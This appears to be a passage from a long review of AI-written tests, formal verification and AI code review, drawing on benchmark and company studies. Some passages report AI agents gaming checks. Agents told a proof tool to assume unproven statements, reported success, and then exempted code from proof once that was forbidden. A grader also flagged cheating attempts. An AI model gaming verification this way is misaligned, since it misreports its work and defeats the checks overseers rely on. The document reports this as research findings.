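Students with AI help produced 119 percent more tests and found about 75 percent more defects, so the number of defects found per test fell somewhat. One likely reason they found more defects is that they had the library's documentation but not its source code, so their expected answers had to come from a description of what the library should do.

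The comparison is weaker than a randomised trial. The group without AI worked more than a decade earlier, and students in the group with AI could withhold their results, which may have removed some poor performers. Seven people in the group without AI found no defects, compared with one in the group with AI. But the ten best performers with AI found 31 different defects between them, compared with 24 for the ten best without it, so the missing results probably don't explain the whole gain.

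*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) found a far larger advantage for AI, but the model was given a description of each bug and the patch that fixed it. People had written their tests without knowing about the bugs. The AI-written tests caught 20 of 29 real Python bugs, while the projects' existing human tests caught five. This is good evidence that a model can write a test to stop a known bug from returning, but little evidence about whether it can find unknown ones.

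### Meta's two kinds of generated test

Meta has used planted faults to guide AI in writing tests that its existing collection lacks. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025) describe the system, called ACH, in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*. It starts from a concern such as a past privacy bug, and a model plants a similar fault in a copy of some code. If the existing tests still pass, a second step judges whether the fault changes the program's behaviour. The model then writes a test that passes on the original code and fails on the faulty copy.

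In late 2024, Meta ran ACH on 10,795 classes (units of code) from its Android apps. It produced 571 new tests, each able to catch a planted fault that no existing test caught. Nearly half of the new tests (277) covered no new lines, so a tool that kept only tests that increased coverage would have discarded them. Engineers accepted 73 percent of the tests they reviewed and judged 36 percent relevant to privacy.

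Every ACH test must pass on the current code, because its purpose is to catch later mistakes. It therefore can't reveal a fault that is already there, and it may even fail when someone fixes that fault, as in the shop example.

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Meta system that checks a change for faults before it is merged. A model infers what the change is for and lists ways it could go wrong. The model plants each of those mistakes in the old version of the code and writes tests that pass on the old version but fail when the mistake is present. The system runs these tests on the proposed change. A failure means that the change altered some existing behaviour, which the programmer may have intended.

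Software can't easily determine whether a change in behaviour was intended, so Meta asks the engineer. AI and rule-based filters first remove most of the unpromising test failures, which reduced the human work of reviewing them by about 70 percent. Over six weeks in autumn 2025, the team sent 41 engineers a short message asking whether a change was intended. Eight of the messages were about real bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures.

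The system's precision was only 20 percent, but engineers could dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes. Even at ten minutes each, the 33 false alarms would have taken five and a half hours, which is little time to spend on averting four serious failures. The system examined only changes that another model had marked as high-risk, and Meta doesn't know how many bugs it missed. It also uses the old version of the code as its standard for correct behaviour, so it is of little use for new features, which have no earlier version.

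### What passing tests leave out

Researchers usually score coding agents by whether their patches pass a fixed set of tests. The best-known benchmark of this kind, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, with tests the agent can't see. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined whether the people who run such projects would accept the patches that pass.

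Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the problems. The main analysis used patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier. They didn't know who or what had written each patch, and they approved only 68 percent of the human-written ones. METR therefore divided the AI approval rates by 0.68, so that a model whose patches did as well as the human ones would score 100 percent.

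Even with this generous adjustment, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests did not meet the maintainers' standard. The average share of problems solved was 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' judgement than by the tests, and 35 points lower without the adjustment. METR also estimated the length of task, measured by how long it would take a person, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, this was about 50 minutes according to the tests and eight minutes according to the maintainers.

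Faults that the tests missed explain only part of the gap. Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and others because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which no ordinary test would catch. The agents also had only one attempt, while a human contributor could revise a patch after feedback. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the gap may have changed a good deal since then.

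A newer study of the same benchmark looks only at behaviour. In Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85.0 percent of the 500 problems according to the hidden tests. An AI auditor then searched for inputs on which each passing patch behaved differently from the official fix. Only 58.2 percent of the problems remained solved. That means the auditor found a difference in about 32 percent of the passing patches. (The paper's own figure, 26.8 percent, is the drop as a share of all 500 problems.)

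A patch that differs from the official fix can still be correct, because the original request may have allowed either behaviour. This seems to be true of many of the supposedly wrong patches in the Django study. OpenAI warns in a post on coding evaluations that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict, because people wrote them to check one particular solution. Tests can both accept faulty programs and reject sound ones, usually because nobody stated precisely what the program should do.

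### What a proof establishes

A formal specification is such a statement, written in a language precise enough for logic. It usually consists of preconditions, which describe what must be true before a piece of code runs (for example, that a list contains only numbers), and postconditions, which describe what must be true when it finishes. A proof shows that if the preconditions hold when the code starts, the postconditions will hold when it finishes.

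A program called a proof checker examines the proof. In Lean, a person or an AI writes the proof, and a small, trusted core confirms that each step follows. Dafny and Verus (a tool for Rust code) hand most of the reasoning to an automated solver, and the author adds hints where the solver can't finish the proof alone. In either case, nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. This suits AI well, because a language model can be useful even if the checker rejects many of its attempts before accepting one.

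The specification is harder to check. For a function that sorts numbers from smallest to largest, a natural postcondition is that no number in the output is larger than the one after it. But a program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each appearing the same number of times.

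| Postcondition | An output it permits for the input 3, 1, 3 |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | An empty list |
| The output is in order and contains the same values | 1, 3 |
| The output is in order and contains each value as many times as the input does | 1, 3, 3 |

Only the last version requires the program to sort. It still leaves out speed, so it would permit a program that tries every possible arrangement until it finds one in order. A list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 quintillion arrangements.

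The same difficulty arises in practical code. In one SWE-Proof problem, Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, cut off part of a histogram because it miscalculated the chart's boundaries. Requiring only that every point lie inside the boundaries would allow an absurdly large chart, so Ma and colleagues' specification also requires each of the four sides to touch a point.

### How well AI writes verified code

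In 2025, models proved short programs correct far more often in some languages than in others. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gave them specifications and asked for both code and proof. The models succeeded on 82 percent of tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean.

Models can now handle small projects with several connected files. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) adapted 43 real code repositories to Lean, wrote 2,705 specifications for them and gave agents 90 minutes per repository to write the code and the proofs. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting completed 27 of the 43, while Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight, partly because it ran out of time.

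GPT-5.5 proved 87 percent of the individual specifications, so it had often proved most of a project that it failed to complete. But the code may violate a specification that GPT-5.5 did not prove. The hardest specifications concerned a whole project, and proving them required long chains of intermediate results. In a typical run, GPT-5.5 wrote about 65 lines of code and more than 1,000 lines of proof.

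The agents sometimes made the proofs easier by replacing a clever algorithm with a simpler, slower one that met the same specification. This was legitimate because the specification had no speed requirement. But the grader rejected 14 percent of GPT-5.5's remaining failures as attempts to cheat.

Much larger projects followed in the autumn. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs average nearly 1.5 million lines per library, which is too long for a person to read but not for the proof checker to process. In November, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) described how Google DeepMind's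 agents wrote over three million lines of Lean proof for the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal.

Both projects proved properties of the compiled program, the machine instructions that a processor runs. Their proofs therefore account for faults that the compiler introduces, which a proof about source code can miss. The proofs still cover only selected properties, so a library that satisfies every security property in its specification could give a wrong answer to an ordinary calculation.

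Ordinary bug fixes are different because someone first has to turn a vague complaint into a specification. SWE-Proof tested this step separately with Claude Opus 4.8.

| What the agent had | Problems solved, according to the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The problem description | 85.0% |
| The description and a proof checker, with instructions to write its own specification | 84.8% |
| The description and the location of the code to change | 88.2% |
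| The description, a proof checker and a correct specification | 95.1% |

The second and fourth rows are averages over three proof systems. A correct specification removed about two thirds of the failures, and only about a third of that gain came from knowing where to edit. When the agent wrote its own specification, it gained nothing. In a separate test, only 56 percent of the specifications the model wrote passed an audit. Most of the others described some functions correctly but left out part of what the user asked for.

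The 95 percent figure probably overstates a little how much specifications help. Ma and colleagues' system could see the official fix and the hidden tests when it wrote the correct specifications, so they answered questions that the original complaint had left open. In normal work, somebody would have to answer those questions first. Answering them may account for a large part of the benefit, and a team could get some of that benefit by talking carefully with the user.

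Trying to prove that code meets its specification doesn't reliably reveal a bad specification. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of verified code generation in Lean, found that proof attempts exposed only about half of the flawed specifications. For most of the others, the models wrote code that met the flawed specification and proved that it did. Specifications that were too weak escaped detection most easily because they can be met by simpler code, such as code that returns an empty list instead of sorting the one it was given.

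### Faults outside the proof

Philipp, an engineer at the German security company secunet, supervised AI agents while they wrote and verified a large collection of security software (Philipp, 2026, *The Prover Is the Judge*). An automated tool proved all 49,280 statements needed to verify the software, but the software still contained faults.

One error was in the agent's implementation of SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote computers. The two computers derive encryption keys by combining several values in an order set by the standard, and the agent had swapped two of them. All the proofs succeeded because they covered crashes and memory errors, not the order of the values. The initial exchange also worked. The connection failed only when the program sent its first encrypted message to OpenSSH, an independent implementation. If both ends had run the agent's code, they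 would have derived the same wrong keys, and the test would have passed.

In another fault, the agent's code for an encryption method was correct for the method's smallest size but wrong for the larger ones. The proofs succeeded for all sizes, but published test values for the larger ones exposed the mistake.

The agents also tried to bypass the proof tool. When one couldn't prove certain statements, it added instructions for the tool to assume they were true, and then reported success. After Philipp prohibited this, the agents began marking pieces of code as exempt from proof instead. Some exemptions were necessary, so a person had to review them.

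Faults can also lie in the software that a verified program runs on. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents had written and verified. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. The blogger had Claude fuzz the library, running it on huge numbers of odd or damaged inputs to see whether it failed.

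After 105 million runs, Claude had found no memory errors in the verified code, although this kind of software has a long history of them. But it found two bugs that the proofs didn't cover. The part of the library that reads ZIP archives had no proofs, and a tiny file with a false, enormous stated size made it run out of memory and crash. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the software that every Lean program needs to run. The proofs had assumed that the runtime worked. Lean's developers fixed the runtime bug in April (Lean, 2026).

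The proof checker can be faulty too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a past bug of this kind in Lean and advises readers to run further tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on it. Such bugs are rare, and a checker is much smaller than the software it helps to verify. The more likely problem is that a proof is sound but proves something other than what the reader thinks it does.

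### When a specification is easier to review than code

When code has a machine-checked proof, reviewers can check the specification instead of reading the implementation for mistakes. They ask whether the specification describes the right behaviour, which parts of the program it covers and what it assumes. This saves work when the specification is much shorter than the code, as it is for sorting and compression. Few people could confidently review a fast compression algorithm, but most programmers can understand the requirement that decompression return the original data. They might also notice that this requirement doesn't ensure the compressed file is smaller.

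The saving grows when the specification stays the same while the code changes, because the checker can verify each new version without anyone having to review it. Suppose a specification takes an hour to review and the code takes ten. If an agent rewrites the code five times to make it faster, reviewing all six versions takes 60 hours, while reviewing the specification still takes one. Reusing a specification like this is the clearest way for checking to keep pace with a large rise in output.

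An independent standard also helps, because the reviewer can compare the specification with it line by line. Much of Philipp's software implemented published standards, and the agents saved a lot of human work there. A junior developer had needed about six weeks to write and verify one encryption method to a similar level. With the agents, Philipp spent about six hours supervising. From this one comparison, and allowing for time spent reviewing and preparing the agents' instructions, Philipp estimates that the agents reduced human effort by a factor of 20 to 40.

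For everyday changes, reading a specification instead of the code may save no time. The official fixes in SWE-bench Verified change 14 lines on average, and the specification for the Matplotlib fix is nearly as long as the code that satisfies it. Proofs also don't ensure that code is clear to the next programmer, so a reviewer who needed it to be clear would have to read both. The agents in Philipp's project left duplicated code and inconsistent comments, even though every proof had succeeded.

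Proofs help even less with business rules. A specification for the shop's delivery fee would state that the fee is zero if the total is at least €50 and €5 otherwise, which is practically the same as the program. Someone who misread the policy would make the same mistake in both, and the proof would still succeed. Asking the shop what happens at exactly €50 and writing one test takes less work than a proof.

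## What happened at firms when AI sped up writing

Benchmarks and trials usually test one tool on one task. At a company, the number of code changes, the care reviewers take and the tools they use all shift at once, and only records kept over months or years show the combined result. Several research teams now have such records, and all found that AI sped up writing code, but they disagree on what happened to quality.

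Estimates of how much AI speeds up writing code vary widely. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists controlled experiments in which developers finished isolated tasks 21 to 56 percent faster. It also cites a study in which early-2025 tools made experienced open-source developers 19 percent slower, and another in which 16,223 Microsoft engineers opened about 40 percent more pull requests in their weeks of heaviest AI use. Differences in study length probably explain part of the spread, because gains at the company He, Agarwal and colleagues studied took most of a year to build up.

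### Separating AI from everything else

Companies rarely hand out AI tools at random. Keen developers adopt first, and output also rises and falls with deadlines, holidays and hiring. A before-and-after comparison would credit all of that to AI. The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among people whose AI use stayed the same. With invented numbers:

- Developers who start using AI go from 20 pull requests a month to 30, a rise of 10.
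- Colleagues whose AI use doesn't change go from 20 to 24 over the same months, a rise of 4.

The estimated effect of AI is the difference between the two rises, or 6 pull requests a month, because whatever raised the colleagues' output by 4 presumably raised the adopters' output by 4 as well.

That assumption is called parallel trends, and the method depends on it. Researchers can check whether the two groups followed similar trends before anyone adopted the tool, but they can't rule out that some developers decided to work harder in the same month they started using AI.

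Developers also start using AI at different times, so researchers align the data by each developer's first month of use. In this "staggered" version, the method subtracts too much if early adopters are still speeding up when they serve as the comparison group for later adopters. Newer formulas avoid this by comparing each adopter only with people who haven't adopted yet.

### A company that set out to double its output

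He and colleagues studied a mid-sized company that sells business software and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company placed no limit on AI spending. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of who used AI and how much.

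Little changed at first, but ten months later the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. By then, the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-written, up from almost none. Monthly spending on Claude Code had risen from $42 to $856 per developer since July 2025.

How much of this doubling AI caused is less certain. He and colleagues' main estimate is that using AI had raised a developer's output by 46 percent by April 2026. About 12 percent came as a jump on adoption, and the rest built up with use. The gradual part is only a correlation, since developers who ship more code also accumulate more AI-written code. When the researchers treated adoption as a single step instead, the estimate ranged from 14 to 42 percent depending on the formula, and the two formulas designed to avoid the staggered-adoption problem gave the lowest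 figures. Those figures may be too low, because the formulas count the steep company-wide rise of early 2026 as an effect of the date rather than of AI. About a third of the developers in the group without AI had also opened at least one pull request with the AI label, which would shrink the measured effect too.

The cause of the increase hardly matters to reviewers, who face all of it either way. But it does matter whether the increase reflects more work, because once a company counts pull requests, developers can reach the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

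Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31 to 22 percent. New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. Some of the added code could still be padding, since AI tends to write wordy code, and the researchers couldn't measure what the extra lines accomplished.

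Adoption raised output by 44 percent in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller gain is not statistically different from zero. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference.

### Who read the extra code

The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, because it had more developers and they worked faster. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

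| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only a silent approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

A silent approval is an approval without any written comments. The reviewer may have read the change carefully and found no problems, or may not have read it at all.

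For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had about 310 in April 2026. Based on the shares in the table, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Reviewers still commented on about as many pull requests each as before (the median stayed at around three a month), while silent approvals and AI reviews accounted for nearly all the growth.

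Among pull requests that people reviewed, AI-labelled ones took about 20 percent longer to get from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also received about 9 percent more human comments, but went through no more rounds of revision.

Changes that received a written human review also took longer to merge. Before the surge, nine in ten of them went from first commit to merge within 63 hours. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The equivalent figure for all merged changes peaked near 66 hours and then fell because more of them skipped written human review, so the drop doesn't show that the bottleneck had cleared.

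In the formula for escaped defects, output (V) tripled, and the share of remaining defects that human reviewers catch (h) very likely fell. Whether more defects reached users depends on how many the AI reviewers caught, and the company's records are poor evidence of that.

### Why a flat revert rate is weak evidence

The usual warning signs of declining quality did not appear. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-labelled change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these results can't support a stronger claim.

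Many teams fix a bug with a new change instead of a revert. An error in code that runs at the end of the financial year may stay hidden for months. The share of AI-written code rose most steeply after November 2025, and the records stop in April 2026, so a lot of that code had been in use for less than six months.

Growth in volume also lowers the revert rate, because changes are reverted some time after they are merged. Suppose a team merges 100 changes a month and reverts 2 percent of them, each two months after the merge. The team then adopts AI, and 3 percent of the next 100 changes are faulty. By the time it reverts those three, it is merging 150 changes a month. Three out of 150 is 2 percent, so the revert rate is the same even though the share of faulty changes has risen by half. Even if that share did stay steady, the total number of faults would rise with volume.

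Comparing AI-labelled changes with the rest doesn't solve this, because nobody assigned the label at random, and developers may give AI the safer jobs. After the target was announced, AI-labelled pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier work. This figure doesn't measure how often AI-written changes were later undone. GitHub can create a revert at the press of a button, so people probably have little reason to ask AI for one.

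The measure of follow-up fixes is even coarser. The researchers checked whether the same developer opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week of a pull request. That happened after roughly 45 percent of pull requests, because developers who open dozens a month nearly always have another fix coming soon. After AI-labelled changes, developers were 5.3 points more likely to open a fix, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a feature, so they may have been busier. A moderate rise in faults could easily go unnoticed among so much unrelated activity, and the measure misses any fault that a colleague repaired.

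A better measure would be the share of merged changes that someone had to undo or repair within a fixed period after merging, perhaps six months, reported alongside the total number of failures.

### Slower reviews at 655 firms

A company with a public target and an unlimited AI budget may not be typical. Chen and Stratton used records from hundreds of firms that subscribe to Jellyfish, a service that tracks the work of engineering teams. They compared firms that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted later or not at all. Legal checks, security approval and pilot projects delay adoption much longer at some firms than at others, and they assumed that these delays have little to do with how fast a firm was growing.

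Their data also include finished work. Many firms record each task as an "issue" in a program called Jira and mark it resolved once the code is running for users. The paper has changed a good deal since its August 2026 version. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) gives the results of the November update.

| After firms adopted coding agents | August version | November version |
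|---|---|---|
| Firms in the sample | 718 | 655 |
| Data end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No significant rise | +13.7%, borderline significant |

The August version's best-known finding, that agents produced more code but no more finished work, is now less certain. The new estimate of the rise in resolved issues is slightly above 12 percent, the largest rise consistent with the earlier data. The later data cover better tools and more experienced users, so this could be a real improvement. But resolved issues still grew less than a third as much as lines of code. Larger issues don't seem to explain the gap. In the August version, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and the average predicted time didn't change.

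The delay was in review. In the November figures, the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1 percent. Estimated separately, the wait before a reviewer starts rose by 59.9 percent and the review itself took 58.5 percent longer. Comments per change rose by 38.6 percent. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms used 22.7 percent less labour for coding and 43.4 percent more for review.

Firms can't expand review quickly, because reviewers need to know the code. In 82.8 percent of reviews, the reviewer was already familiar with it. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article on the August version, describes a junior engineer whose project had one authorised approver. That approver, a senior colleague, could look at the work about once a week, so faster coding would only lengthen the engineer's queue.

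### Poorer drafts or stricter rules

Volume alone can explain the longer waits, but not the extra comments on each change. Those comments may mean that AI drafts are worse. In the August version, according to Pipeline Mag, requests for changes per pull request nearly doubled while the size of pull requests stayed flat. The November figures also suggest little growth in size. If lines of code rose by 44 percent and pull requests by 35.7 percent, the average pull request grew by only about 6 percent, too little to explain 38.6 percent more comments.

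Firms may also have made their review standards stricter. One of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed said that after AI-written code caused outages, the company required a senior engineer to approve all such code. A rule like that would lengthen the wait for approval even if drafts were as good as before, and senior reviewers might also ask for more changes.

Poorer drafts seem to explain the extra comments better than approval rules do, but the rules could account for some of the waiting. One interview can't show how common such rules are. The explanations also overlap. The firm in that interview tightened its rules because bad code had got through.

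Drafts may not have got much worse, though. In the eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues, people spent up to 60 percent longer on identical code when it had an AI label, so suspicion alone can make reviews longer. At the company that doubled its output, AI-labelled changes went through no more rounds of revision than others, but this is less reassuring because so many of the company's approvals were silent.

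The two explanations lead to different predictions. Code written without AI would also draw more requests for changes if firms had raised standards for everyone. If AI drafts were worse, reviewers would send them back more often even without knowing which code came from AI. Publishing either comparison would help show which explanation is right.

AI reviewers don't seem to have relieved the pressure much. Woodruff reports that 79.1 percent of the firms had adopted an AI review tool, but that people still did most of the reviewing and wrote most of the comments. Whether a firm has such a tool is evidently a poor guide to how many changes the tool examines. Chen and Stratton's results therefore mostly describe AI-assisted writing followed by human checking, and don't show how a firm would fare if AI did most of the checking.

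In their simulation, if review keeps improving at its present pace, software output rises 57.8 percent by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises 341.4 percent. Woodruff worries that managers will pursue the larger increase by approving more changes automatically, which shortens review times as effectively as better checking would.

### From code to releases to use

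Demirer and colleagues examined whether the gain carried through to the software that people install. Their data cover more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and include records of which AI tools they used. So many developers now use AI privately that a clean comparison group is hard to find, so the researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Other changes between the two years could therefore be mistaken for effects of AI. As a check, they ran the same comparison on coding tools that don't use AI.

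The paper reports that autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside a developer brought the total gain to about 140 percent, and adding agents that work alone until a task is done brought it to 180 percent. The table shows output after a developer adopts all three tools, as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been.

| Measure of output | Multiple |
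|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Most of the gain disappeared before review. Lines of code rose seventeenfold, but commits, which developers record before they ask for a review, rose less than threefold. Agents may write far more lines for the same job, or developers may discard much of the output. Review can explain only the later drop, from 2.5 times as many pull requests to 1.3 times as many releases.

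That last drop fits the weak-link model, in which the stages that still need people limit total output, but the number of releases is also an imprecise measure of output. A project that releases monthly can put twice as many improvements into each version without releasing more often. In a June 2026 post about the paper, the blogger at muratbuffalo objects that software isn't made on a conveyor belt, since a single commit often changes fifty files. The blogger still finds the simplification useful for showing that coordination between people slows the later stages.

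Demirer and colleagues then looked at four marketplaces: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new applications has grown since mid-2025, sharply in two of the stores and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a larger share failed to attract even a modest number of users. The extra applications may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which nobody rates publicly and the author's colleagues have to use.

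Some code fails even earlier, in the automated checks. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* cites an analysis by CircleCI, which sells a service that automatically builds and tests code. Across 28 million runs on that service, CircleCI found that the number of runs rose by 59 percent, but the median team's activity on the main version of its code fell by 7 percent. Only 70.8 percent of builds succeeded, the lowest share in five years. A few very busy teams could account for much of the overall rise, so the contrast may exaggerate the change at a typical team. Failed builds are also partly good news, since each one stopped a fault before a person had to look at it.

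### Why the studies disagree about quality

He and colleagues had earlier used difference-in-differences to study open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor. That study, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2026), found that development sped up in the short term while the code became more complex over the long term. Complex code has more branches and special cases for a reader to keep in mind, so even when it is correct, the next change takes longer to write and review.

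The two studies of companies found no such decline. Reverts stayed flat at the company with the target, and bug reports per developer showed no significant change across Chen and Stratton's firms. If the number of bug reports really stayed the same while each developer opened 35.7 percent more pull requests, there were about 26 percent fewer reports per pull request and about 12 percent fewer per resolved issue. Checking would then have kept pace with writing by every measure used so far, including the total number of defects.

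However, people did most of that checking, and it took them 43 percent more labour, so the favourable figures are better evidence for human review than for AI review. Bug reports also arrive late, and the data don't cover outages. Woodruff adds that firms that pay to have their engineering measured may be more disciplined than most.

The studies disagree about quality partly because they measure different things. Some count bug reports and reverts, which appear only after faulty code has caused trouble. Others measure complexity, which researchers can calculate as soon as the code is written. A project could have few bug reports and reverts for a year or more while its code grows more complex. If that complexity does lead to bugs later, the company studies ended too soon to show it.

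The settings also differ, since a company can assign engineers to review code and insist that someone fix a fault, while many open-source projects depend on volunteers with limited time. The company that doubled its output gained much less in its older repositories, so results may not carry over between newer and older code.

The studies agree more closely on workload. Pull requests increased faster than people's capacity to review them, both at the single company and across the 655 firms. The typical firm in Chen and Stratton's data let changes wait and commented on them more, but the company in the other study let more of them through without a written human comment. The company's target may partly explain this, because when everybody's success depends on merged pull requests, a reviewer who holds one up works against the goal. The company also had AI reviewers on 84 percent of its pull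 requests and had begun to approve some changes automatically, so people may have felt safer saying less.

It is hard to tell from the company's records whether they were right to feel safer, because AI review spread in the same months as AI writing, better models and the pressure to merge more. A flat revert rate could mean that the AI reviewers caught the faults people no longer looked for, or that the faults the AI reviewers missed had not yet surfaced.

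## What happened where AI reviewers were deployed

Other studies directly examine AI reviewers in everyday use. They record how long reviews took, what the AI commented on and how code authors responded. Some come from companies that sell the tool they studied.

### Speed in 207 open-source projects

The largest study, *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), covers 1.02 million pull requests from May 2022 to February 2026. It divides the history of each of 207 open-source projects into three periods. In the period before AI, only people and conventional bots reviewed code. The language-model period began when a model that comments on the changed code first took part in a review. The agent period began with the first review by an AI agent, which can also look up other files and run tools.

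Nearly half of the projects adopted AI reviewers gradually. Others relied heavily on language-model reviewers from the start, and the rest used them little but adopted agents quickly. The researchers measured the time from opening a pull request to the decision on it, divided by the size of the change.

| How the project adopted AI reviewers | Share of projects | Pull requests an agent reviewed in the agent period | Days per thousand lines before AI | Days per thousand lines in the agent period |
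|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 46% | 36% | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| Early, with language models | 22% | 93% | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Late, with agents | 32% | 76% | 10.4 | 5.9 |

Reviews became significantly faster among the gradual and late adopters, but not among the early adopters. Reviews ended up taking between five and six days in all three groups, so the early adopters may have had less room to improve. The figures can't show how much of the speed-up AI caused, because each project chose when and how to adopt it.

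Dividing by size also makes the measure hard to interpret. If a 100-line change and a 200-line change each wait a day, the first scores ten days per thousand lines and the second scores five. This matters when comparing reviews within the agent period, because agents tended to take part in reviews of larger changes. It matters less for the trend over time. The share of pull requests with more than 500 changed lines stayed flat while the share that took more than two days fell, so at least some of the improvement seems real.

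Part of the time saved came from shorter human reviews. In 75 to 95 percent of reviews started by an agent or involving several agents, the agents posted a summary of the change and a person answered with one short comment. In one example, a reviewer responded to an agent's summary of a bug fix by saying they couldn't reproduce the bug but the change looked reasonable, and the fix was accepted. That may be a sensible use of a volunteer's time, but a reviewer who relied on the AI would do the same, and the timing data are not enough to distinguish the two.

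### Counting process faults instead of defects

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the gains in speed "do not translate into better review quality", and *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) repeats the finding in its survey of earlier work. Zhong and colleagues counted "review smells", which are signs that a team has run a review badly. They didn't count bugs, so the finding doesn't show whether AI reviewers caught more of them.

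| Review smell | When a pull request has it |
|---|---|
| Sleeping Review | The decision took more than two days |
| Review Buddies | One reviewer handles at least half of the author's pull requests |
| Large Changeset | More than 500 lines changed |
| Ping-Pong | Reviewers requested changes more than three times |
| Missing Context | The description is empty or lacks a linked issue or other context |
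| Lack of Review | Nobody except the author took part |

The smells have some basis in research on human review. Earlier studies linked low participation to more defects after release, and found that large changes receive less useful comments. But as an overall score, the smells do little to separate good reviews from bad ones, because between 81 and 84 percent of pull requests had at least one smell before any AI reviewer was introduced.

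The overall smell rate rose significantly only among the early adopters. Compared with the time before AI, their rate was 8.0 percentage points higher in the language-model period and 4.4 points higher in the agent period. Within those two periods, 69 to 76 percent of human-only reviews had a smell, compared with 78 to 94 percent of most kinds of review that involved AI. Nearly all of that difference comes from one smell, Review Buddies, which appeared in 16 percent of human-only reviews, 60 percent of reviews with a language model and 53 percent of those with an agent.

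The rule counts AI reviewers as reviewers, so a bot that reviews everything triggers it automatically. Suppose an author opens ten pull requests, and five colleagues review two each. None of the ten has the smell. The project then adds an AI reviewer that comments on all ten, while the colleagues continue as before. Now one reviewer covers all of the author's work, so every pull request has the smell, even though each gets more review than before.

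Zhong and colleagues argue that relying on the same AI reviewer narrows the range of perspectives. The worry is reasonable, since models miss some of the same problems that other models and people miss. But the range narrows only if the AI replaces human reviewers or makes them less attentive. Recalculating the rule for human reviewers alone would show whether code authors were getting feedback from fewer people.

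Lack of Review has the opposite flaw. Because any AI reviewer counts as a participant, a project with no human reviewers would have a perfect record on this rule if a bot reviewed every change. The smell score can therefore move in the opposite direction from the quality of review. The study is good evidence that AI reviewers are now routine in many busy projects and that reviews in most of those projects became faster, but it doesn't show whether more or fewer defects got through.

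### Suggestions that authors adopt

A more direct sign of usefulness is whether authors change their code after an AI comment. In the study of 278,790 review conversations described earlier, authors adopted a much smaller share of AI code suggestions than of human ones. But AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673, so authors adopted similar numbers from each, about 14,600 from AI and 14,500 from people. Authors did not adopt the other 73,000 or so AI suggestions.

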